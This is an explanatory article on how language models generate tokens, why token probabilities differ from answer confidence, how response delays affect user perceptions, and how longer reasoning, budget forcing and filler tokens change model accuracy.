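# Making a language model reason more carefully when it is unsure, and why token probabilities do not measure confidence in the answer

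## How a language model writes an answer, and four ways to slow it down

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer a question by continuing a transcript that contains it. Their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones, so a natural proposal is to slow them down, at least when they are unsure. Whether this helps depends on how they are slowed down, because a system can take longer to answer without doing any more computation. It also depends on measuring how unsure the model is, and the most convenient measure, the probability the model gives to the next word, does not measure confidence in the answer.

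### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The unit of text is the token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. Small changes, such as capitalizing the word "red" or putting a space before it, can produce a different token.

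A model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far, including the question, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This is called sampling. The process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. In ordinary use the software doesn't change earlier tokens, so the model can only correct a mistake later in the text.

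A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, 88% and 12% at 0.5, and 62% and 38% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models. They followed a common convention of using greedy decoding for ordinary models and temperature 0.6 for models that reason at length, to let those models explore different paths. A low temperature makes a model more predictable but not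 more careful, because the scores come from the same computation at any temperature.

Even greedy decoding does not guarantee the same text twice. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran identical inputs through two widely used inference programs. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the hardware, the software and the number of requests in the batch stayed fixed, except for a few compressed models whose code adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Changing the batch size could change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, but the contents of the other requests had no effect. On a busy shared service, the batch size can vary from one minute to the next, so the same question can be processed with slightly different rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, that could change which one is chosen.

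The newest commercial models no longer offer some of these controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests whenever reasoning is switched on, along with the option that returns log probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. A method that reads next-token probabilities may therefore be unavailable on the models a builder wants to use, though anyone who runs a model with downloadable parameters can still use it.

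### The computation behind one token

To produce a token, the network passes numbers through a stack of layers. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the usual rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain several alternative blocks and run only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters add to the computation. Mixtral-8×7B, an example from Prucs and colleagues, runs two of its eight experts for each token and so uses a quarter of the parameters in those blocks.

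On top of this comes attention, the part of the network through which the computation for a new token draws on the earlier text. Its cost grows with the amount of that text. For a network of the older, standard design, *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) derives the number of operations behind one output token as

$$24h^2l\left(1 + \frac{i}{6h}\right)$$

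where $h$ is the width of the network, $l$ the number of layers and $i$ the number of tokens already present. The part outside the bracket is the two operations per parameter, and the fraction inside is attention. A network 4,096 wide with 32 layers has about 6.4 billion parameters in those layers and needs about 12.9 billion operations per token. A thousand tokens of earlier text add 4% to that. Attention costs as much as everything else only once the text reaches 24,576 tokens.

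The formula does not depend on what the token is. A model that writes "the product of 4,817 and 392 is" and then a number uses practically the same computation for the trivial word "of" as for the first digit of the result, which requires a multiplication. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) points out that most large language models still work this way. An ordinary model cannot use more computation for a hard token, so if a question needs more calculation than one pass through the layers can supply, the extra has to come from somewhere else.

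### Four meanings of "slower"

Someone who asks for a slower model may want the text to appear later or more gradually, more reasoning before the answer, several answers to compare, or more computation inside the network for each token. Every option except the first changes the computation.

One way to slow down an answer is to display it more slowly. An answer of 300 tokens, about 225 words, takes 12 seconds to appear at 25 tokens a second and 3 seconds at 100. The computation and the text are identical at both speeds. The delay may change how a reader responds to the answer, but it cannot correct a mistake in it.

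Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells an option to speed up output. The option, described in Anthropic's *Fast mode*, delivers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities", and doubles the price for Claude Opus 5.5. By November 2026 Anthropic also offered it for Claude Fable 5.2, again saying that quality stays the same. These are the vendor's claims, not measurements, and a different serving configuration could introduce the small rounding differences that Cankaya observed. But the way a model generates text gives no reason to expect faster output to be worse.

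Pauses can also mislead. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6, sometimes stops for several seconds in the middle of an answer while safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content, review the output. The model does no extra reasoning during this pause, though it may look like hesitation over a difficult point.

Writing more reasoning tokens lets a model spend more computation on a question, even though the computation per token is fixed. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem in writing before it gives its final answer, largely by rewarding attempts that end well. This written work, also called a chain of thought, consists of ordinary tokens, each of which requires another pass through the network. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones through attention, so the model can use an intermediate result in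 the next step. Users often do not see the reasoning tokens, but they pay for them. OpenAI bills them as output, and a short visible answer may follow a long hidden chain of thought.

Developers now control how much a model reasons mostly through an "effort" setting. GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels, from low to max. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons, and the setting controls how deeply. Anthropic found that asking for a direct answer in the prompt did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, fast mode gives faster answers of the same quality at a higher price, while lower effort shortens the reasoning and may reduce quality on complex tasks. Unlike displaying the text more slowly, more reasoning changes the computation behind the answer, though it does not always improve the answer.

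A system can also draw several complete answers to the same question and compare them. Because sampling involves some randomness, the model takes different routes on different attempts. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 48 responses per question at temperature 0.7, divided them into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and chose each group's answer by majority vote. Drawing more answers takes proportionally more computation but doesn't always improve accuracy. On competition mathematics with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, groups of two did no better than single answers (51.7% correct against 51.8%), presumably because two answers that disagree leave a tie.

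Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For essays or computer code, a scoring program can pick the best candidate instead. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that drawing more samples does not help voting when the samples all share the same mistake, or scoring when the scorer cannot recognise the right candidate.

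The remaining possibility is to do more computation inside the network before each token appears. Some experimental designs send the numbers through the same layers repeatedly, which increases the effective depth without adding visible text. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* and *AdaPonderLM* (2026) both study networks that vary the number of rounds from token to token. The idea is appealing because it would let a model do more computation for the digit than for the word "of". The evidence for it is hard to judge because, according to *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, researchers have rarely tested such designs on tasks where anyone knows which tokens are the hard ones. To address this, the paper uses a set of artificial tasks with adjustable difficulty. Developers also have to build variable depth into a model and train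 it that way, so a customer of an ordinary model cannot switch it on.

All four ways can look the same from the outside. The comparison below assumes that the 300-token answer comes from the 6.4-billion-parameter network described earlier, on a machine that produces 100 tokens a second. It leaves out the computation for attention and for reading the question.

| What the system does | Tokens produced | Operations | Time until the answer is complete |
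|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the answer at full speed | 300 | 3.9 trillion | 3 seconds |
| Shows the same answer at 25 tokens a second | 300 | 3.9 trillion | 12 seconds |
| Writes 900 reasoning tokens first | 1,200 | 15.5 trillion | 12 seconds |
| Draws four answers, one after another | 1,200 | 15.5 trillion | 12 seconds |
| Runs the layers four times for each token | 300 | 15.5 trillion | 12 seconds |

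The last four rows take the same amount of time, though one of them requires only a quarter as much computation as the others. A machine with enough spare capacity could also generate the four answers in parallel and finish in little more than 3 seconds, without doing any less computation. Comparisons between a "slow" system and a "fast" one should therefore count tokens or operations as well as seconds.

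### Putting numbers on uncertainty

Deciding when the extra work is worth its price calls for a measure of doubt. The usual starting point is entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities spreads over the possible outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two equally likely outcomes, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it falls to 0.47 bits, with 0.14 from the likely outcome and 0.33 from the unlikely one. At 99% and 1% it is 0.08 bits, and when one outcome is certain it is zero. Many papers use natural logarithms, which make the entropy of an even split 0.69 instead of 1, so figures from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same units.

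The same formula gives token-level uncertainty when applied to the possible next tokens and answer-level uncertainty when applied to the possible answers. The two values can differ greatly. For answer-level uncertainty, all wordings and lines of reasoning that reach the same answer count together. If a model answers a question ten times, and nine of the replies amount to "1912" and one to "1913", the estimated answer-level entropy is 0.47 bits, however the replies are phrased.

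Low entropy does not prove that an answer is right, because a model can put 99% of its probability on a false one. Testing whether a system's confidence is reliable requires comparing it with how often the answers are right. The system is calibrated if the two match. For example, of 100 answers that each have 70% confidence, a calibrated system gets about 70 right. If it gets 50 right, it is overconfident.

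The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Calculating it involves sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), a gap of 15 points. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%), a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, which papers usually write as 0.11. The result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries, and overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin can cancel out.

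A system can have zero calibration error and still be useless for picking out doubtful answers. For example, if a system is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The scores lack discrimination, which is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5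 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Halving all five scores would completely change their calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because their order would stay the same. A rule that sends the least certain fifth of questions back for more reasoning would work just as well, since it uses only that order. But a percentage that a reader will act on needs to be calibrated.

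## Delaying the text on the screen

Most chat programs stream their answers, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. A program can delay an answer just by holding finished text in memory and releasing it later. This delay can't correct mistakes, but it can change what people think of the answer and perhaps what they do with it. The experiments on this seem contradictory at first, partly because some researchers delayed the first word, some changed the pace of the text, and others only told participants that a result had taken a long time.

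### A pause before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults in the United States to do three short tasks with the help of GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Some had creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The server requested each answer immediately but held it back until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. Each participant had the same delay throughout and saw only a pulsing cursor while waiting, with no label such as "thinking". The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

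Participants then rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44), but the evidence for this is weaker. If delay affected none of the seven ratings, there would still be up to an 18% chance of a result that strong on at least one of them. Trust, clarity, relevance and the number of prompts people sent did not change significantly. Average trust ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the groups.

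The comments help explain the thoughtfulness ratings. About 27% of the 2-second group noticed a delay, compared with 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed one, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. The server was holding back text that GPT-4o had already begun to produce, so the model did no extra thinking during the delay.

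Participants chatted freely, and GPT-4o wrote a new answer to each prompt, so the three groups read different texts from the same model. Random assignment should even out differences in quality on average, which makes the comparison fair but less exact than one between identical texts. Some press accounts wrongly describe the answers as identical. The error may come from NYU Tandon's press release, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, which quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

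### The same text, streamed or all at once

A French government website, compar:IA, has since provided that more exact comparison. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for the better one. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a visitor's opening prompt matched one that the model had recently answered, the software chose at random whether to request a new answer or reuse a stored one. The developers meant stored answers to appear gradually, like new ones, but a bug shortened the pauses, so the typical stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while the typical new answer took 4.3 seconds.

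Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, treated this random draw as an experiment. They analyzed 1,005 votes that picked a winner rather than a tie. Among answers to the same prompt, showing a stored answer at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points.

They also found 265 stored texts that had received such votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. The same text won 57% of the time when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. The form each visitor saw was not randomly assigned for these texts, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the random draw, but it rules out differences in wording as the explanation. Voters could also attach labels to their choice. When the same text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to pick "complete", 12 points more likely to pick "superficial"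 and 7 points more likely to pick "incorrect".

Some of the penalty probably came from the contrast with an answer still being written on the other side of the screen. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and did so for 5.6% of answers when both sides were streamed. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a stored answer next to a streamed one, but only 1.4 points lower when both were stored. The prompts were unusual because only repeated ones could trigger the draw. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers.

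Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, found a much smaller effect under controlled conditions. They asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or a business text and to press a button for an AI continuation. The software paired fixed continuations at random with five styles of presentation. Participants rated reading comfort and text quality on scales from −2 to 2.

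| How the text appeared | Words per minute | Reading comfort | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Backwards, from the last character | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Characters in random order | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 |

Zhou and colleagues had predicted no difference in quality, since the texts were the same. The medium speed scored highest on both ratings, but it beat the fast speed by only 0.14 points in quality. The three forward styles did not differ significantly in trustworthiness. A vote between two answers can magnify a small preference, because a slight edge is enough to win. This may be one reason the effect in the French arena was so large.

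### Longer waits for a streamed answer

If streamed text makes a better impression than text that appears all at once, slower streaming might make a better impression still. Ordinary usage data can't show whether it does, because hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write. Chen and colleagues therefore used delays caused by busy servers, which should have nothing to do with what one visitor asks. For 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, they calculated how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and that amount of text. They then isolated the part of the delay that came from busy servers by checking how slowly the same model was answering everyone else that day.

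These delays had no detectable benefit. The estimated effect of doubling an answer's time ranged from a 5.4 percentage point decrease in its chance of winning to a 1.4 point increase, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait did lower that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The votes could not show this effect, because slowing both answers does not change which one wins. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Among the other four fifths, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share hardly varied. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

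Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in follow-up questions after slower replies in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 to 2025. But most of that drop appeared as soon as replies were slower than the fastest tenth, so no single waiting time is safe for every service. Some people leave because they have what they came for, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since a busy server is unlikely to make more people satisfied. Tan and colleagues saw no such drop in prompts, but their participants were paid to finish three tasks, while visitors to a website can leave.

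### Why slow predictions lost trust

Earlier research on simpler algorithms seems to show the opposite. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants read predictions of student success, product sales or football results and were told how long each had taken, in phrases such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". In the third study, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts from 1 to 7. Forecasts from an algorithm averaged 4.91 when fast and 4.69 when slow. Speed made a much larger difference for forecasts from a human colleague, which were rated higher when slow, averaging 4.85 compared with 3.34 when fast.

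People also preferred fast algorithms when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw 12 football predictions, some labelled with a response time of 1 to 3 seconds and others with 11 to 13 seconds. Each person picked three and earned five pence for each correct one. Fast predictions received 63.5% of the picks.

Efendić and colleagues explain the difference between humans and algorithms by how hard the task seems. About 81% of participants thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. On this explanation, taking time makes a person seem diligent but does not improve people's opinion of an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told two further groups of 100 people that some predictions were very difficult because little information was available. Participants rated these difficult predictions as more accurate when they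 were slow than when they were fast, with no detectable difference between humans and algorithms.

This could reconcile the results with those of Tan and colleagues, if people think that writing good advice for a friend is hard for a chatbot. Nobody has tested that directly. But the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different judgments. Efendić and colleagues' participants thought that a slow algorithm had put in more effort, but they didn't treat the effort as a sign of accuracy. Tan and colleagues' participants likewise judged slower answers more thoughtful, but not more trustworthy.

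It may also matter whether people have something to watch. Efendić and colleagues' participants read about a delay instead of sitting through one, and were given a finished prediction. In 2011 Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described the "labor illusion", the tendency to value a service more when people can see the work being done. As Chen and colleagues recount, people who used a simulated travel site valued it more if they watched it search one airline after another than if identical results appeared at once. Showing the search made people value the site more at every waiting time from 10 to 60 seconds, but longer waits tended to make them value it less. These findings match the French data well, since streaming showed the text being written and slower streaming added nothing. They do less to explain the study by Tan and colleagues, where the text streamed at the same pace for every group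 and a longer wait only meant more time with a pulsing cursor.

A simpler possibility is that text is easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. To test this, Chen and colleagues suggest showing everyone the same streamed answer but telling half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If the advantage of streaming shrinks in that half, people were inferring effort from the display.

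### Giving the reader time to think

Thinking more highly of the same answer doesn't in itself benefit the reader, and it does harm if the answer is wrong. A delay can improve a decision only if the reader uses the time. Designers call this kind of deliberate slowdown "positive friction".

The main evidence that a plain delay can work this way comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes the experiments, which took place online and in person. Participants made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. The quality of the advice and the speed of the algorithm varied between participants. When the algorithm was slow, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, they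 said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

So the delay helped people tell good advice from bad, and did not just raise their trust in all of it. The protection against bad advice was the weaker part of the effect, though it matters most when a model is likely to be wrong. The task also gave participants something to think about, since they could look at the image and make their own estimate, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a fact they don't know has nothing to compare the answer with. In the study by Tan and colleagues, only five people, all in the 9-second groups, mentioned using the delay productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next prompt.

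Later research has mostly combined waiting with asking the user to do something. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that push people to reason before they accept a suggestion. One was a compulsory wait before the AI's suggestion appeared. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), the wait encouraged more analytical thinking and reduced overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Another feature required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that this also reduced overreliance, and cites a separate experiment in which showing the advice after the person's own decision, instead of before it, did not change the time spent on the task. If that holds more widely, asking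 for a first guess is better than an empty pause, because the person then has their own answer to compare with the AI's.

Friction has drawbacks, though, and users may get around it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six kinds of friction on 24 people writing with a chatbot. Participants felt more ownership of the result, but they took longer and reported a heavier workload, and the effects on memory varied between designs. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers using AI to come up with ideas. Some responded to delays by doing other work while the AI ran in the background. One participant who had copied the AI's output word for word rejected friction outright. This is only one case, but it is plausible that the people who most need to slow down are the least willing to.

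One response is to make the obstacle depend on what the user does instead of on elapsed time. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a system that unlocks more of the AI's functions as the user works on the task. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) treats friction as part of the conversation, with pauses and clarifying moves, and links it to longer but more successful exchanges. If a chatbot asks the user a question, the reply gives the model new information, so this kind of friction can change the answer as well as the user's opinion of it.

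### Pacing, progress signals and deception

A designer who only wants streamed text to be comfortable to read can start from reading speed. College-educated adults usually read 200 to 400 words a minute, or roughly 4 to 9 tokens a second. The best-rated speed in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues was about 13 tokens a second. *Andes* (2024), a system for managing the computers that run language models, assumes that the service feels sluggish if text arrives slower than the user reads, and that delivering it faster than that brings no improvement.

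Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, go further and adjust the pace to the difficulty of the text. They assume that reading speeds follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve in which a few people read much faster than the rest. To keep up with a fraction $\alpha$ of readers, the system has to stream at

$$s^{(\alpha)} = e^{\mu + z_\alpha \sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the logarithm of reading speed, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for 95% of readers. Suppose that the median reader manages 6 tokens a second on easy text and 4 on hard text, with a spread of 0.3 for both. The system would then need about 9.8 tokens a second for the easy text and 6.5 for the hard text.

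In tests that included a study with 300 people, Xiao and Yang found that this method could cut computing resource use by up to 16.8% while keeping users satisfied. It frees capacity at any one moment for other users, but doesn't reduce the number of operations behind each token. The pace depends only on how hard the text is to read, so a simple but false sentence would stream quickly. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting readers choose the speed, as some video games do.

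Progress messages can help users understand an unavoidable wait. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased users' trust and sense of transparency. But the message should be true, and "Analyzing your request..." would be false during an artificial delay. If a service pauses for a safety check, as OpenAI says GPT-5.6 sometimes does, the message can give that reason.

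Artificial delays are not new. A press article quoted in the blog post *Slower by Design* reports that the bank Wells Fargo slowed down the eye scanner in its app because customers didn't realise that it had worked. That delay can be defended because it corrected a false belief. A chatbot that waits to seem thoughtful is harder to defend, because its delay creates a false belief. Tan and colleagues mention the term "performative deliberation" for this, and warn that it may mislead novices more easily than experts.

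Others see response time as a legitimate way to increase trust. Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that managers should adjust it so that staff trust algorithmic predictions more, since those predictions tend to be more accurate than people's. But the adjustment would also raise trust in the wrong predictions. Telling users about the delay would remove the deception, and would sacrifice little if the delay is meant to give them time to think, because they can use the time just as well when they know its purpose.

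The experiments give little reason to expect readers to take a delay as a warning that the model is unsure. Tan and colleagues' participants tended to see a pause as a sign of careful thought, or of a bad connection. Delaying only the most doubtful answers could therefore make them seem more thoughtful than the rest.

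## Letting the model reason for longer

A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of calculations in a row before it produces a token. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. To multiply 4,817 by 392 in a single pass, a model would have to form several partial results and combine them inside its layers. If it writes out the steps, it can calculate 4,817 × 400 = 1,926,800, then 4,817 × 8 = 38,536, and then subtract to get 1,888,264. A model with 32 layers can use at most 32 layers in a row to compute its first token, but up to 3,200 by its hundredth, because each token can build on the one before.

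### What written steps add

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They put a few solved examples in front of each question. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples gave only the answers, and 57% when the examples also showed the steps, which led it to write out steps of its own.

Today's reasoning models do this without examples, and at much greater length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens inside them. A reasoning model makes effective use of about as many layers as the ordinary model it came from, so the improvement comes from the longer text and not from deeper computation behind each token. Strategies such as setting sub-goals, working backwards from the goal, checking results and backtracking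 after a dead end also seem to matter. Further training on reasoning improves models that already use these strategies but does little for those that don't.

In research that Hu and colleagues describe, however, models that reconsidered an answer mostly confirmed it, so checking rarely changed the outcome. Including such reflection in the training examples still helped, mainly by improving the model's first attempt.

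Longer reasoning can help a lot on tasks that require a search through many possibilities. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them with reasoning switched off, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium, so nearly all of the benefit came from the move to low effort. The Claude models in the same test solved between 2 and 6 mazes at every setting. More tokens don't help if the model is limited by something else, perhaps its ability to read the picture.

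### Asking the model to think carefully

Asking an ordinary model to be careful can work by making it write out steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" raised an early OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, with no solved examples in the prompt. If the same model were asked to be careful but reply only with a number, it would write no steps, though the wording might still shift its probabilities a little.

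The phrase doesn't help everywhere. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) added a step-by-step instruction in 375 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model on questions about images. The smaller model's accuracy fell in 251 of them. This probably overstates the harm, because the smaller model had originally beaten the larger one in all of these comparisons, and some of those wins must have been luck that a second run would not repeat. The paper suggests that written steps help more when the hard part is reasoning about what is in the image than when it is seeing it.

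Reasoning models already write out steps, so asking for steps can only make them write more. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tried prompts with "think", "think harder" and "ultrathink", combined with a number of tokens to use. The models reasoned for longer when asked for more, but the increase was modest and did not closely follow the number requested. The effort setting is a more direct way to control the length.

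### Extra computation without readable reasoning

Experiments with meaningless tokens show how much extra passes through the network achieve alone, without written results to carry forward.

Sachin Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter model to process a series of "pause" tokens before answering. It gained 18 points on a reading-comprehension test and 8 on commonsense questions, but only 1 on GSM8K. The gains depended on including pauses throughout training. Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced written reasoning steps with rows of dots. Their small models learned to solve artificial puzzles that they could not solve when answering immediately, but they needed carefully designed training examples.

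A dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it can't pass on a partial result the way a written number can. Extra dots let the network do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many it can do in sequence. This may be why pauses helped so little on GSM8K, where each step needs the result of the previous one.

Newer models can make some use of filler without special training. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Filler text before the answer, such as a string of numbers, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Both gains are small compared with what written reasoning adds.

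Repeating a model's layers adds consecutive steps to its computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run a block of its layers as many times as the user chooses. More repeats improved its results on reasoning tests, sometimes substantially, up to about the amount of computation used by a 50-billion-parameter model.

A drawback of all these methods is that nobody can read the intermediate steps. Written reasoning is easier to inspect, although Hu and colleagues warn that it often doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer.

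### Forcing the model to continue

A reasoning model ends its reasoning with a special marker and then writes its answer. Budget forcing, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses software to control when that marker appears. If the model produces the marker too early, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. If the reasoning runs too long, the software inserts the marker itself. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few extra rounds of reasoning raised accuracy, but too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

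Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the method much further. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model trained on reasoning output from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, it wrote an average of 385 reasoning tokens without intervention and solved 82.2% of the problems. Inserting "Wait" until the average reached 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but at 15,980 tokens accuracy fell to 70.3%. Accuracy also rose and then fell for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and on two harder sets of mathematics problems.

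This test is extreme because, by the end, the model has written about 40 times as much as it does when left to stop on its own, on problems meant for schoolchildren. The result shows that more reasoning can make answers worse, but it doesn't show that this happens when the model stops on its own.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by the spread of the answers. After each "Wait" they sampled several final answers, and found that answer-level entropy on GSM8K rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They then describe a simplified case in which answers lie along a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward follows another with variance $\sigma_r^2$, whose centre is a distance $d$ away. The average reward is

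$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\; e^{-d^2/2V}, \qquad V = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

which is highest when $V = d^2$. Suppose that $d = 2$ and $\sigma_r^2 = 1$. The average reward is 0.07 when the variance of the answers is 0.25, rises to 0.12 when it is 3, and is back to 0.07 when it is 24. Some spread lets more answers land near the reward, and too much scatters them past it.

They conclude from this that the early gains are an "illusion" created by randomness. That seems too strong, because a model that solves 87 problems in 100 instead of 82 is more useful, whatever the mechanism. Also, the answers to word problems don't lie on a line, and a near miss doesn't earn part of the reward.

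Another possible explanation is that abandoned attempts and contradictory revisions interfere with later reasoning, because the model attends to everything it has written. Metel and colleagues tested Min-Seek, which keeps only the question, the first round of reasoning and the shortest later round in context. On models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy stayed stable over many more rounds and exceeded budget forcing's best result. If this holds for larger models, the number of tokens is less of a problem than which earlier text the model attends to.

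### Tasks that get harder with thought

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model worse. In one, the model reads a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", then up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With its longest reasoning, its accuracy was 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and about 80% when they were code. In its written reasoning, it often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with the code distractions improved when it reasoned for longer.

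In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning shifted some models from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant features. A few solved examples in the prompt largely fixed this. All the models also had trouble keeping track of clues in logic puzzles as their reasoning grew longer.

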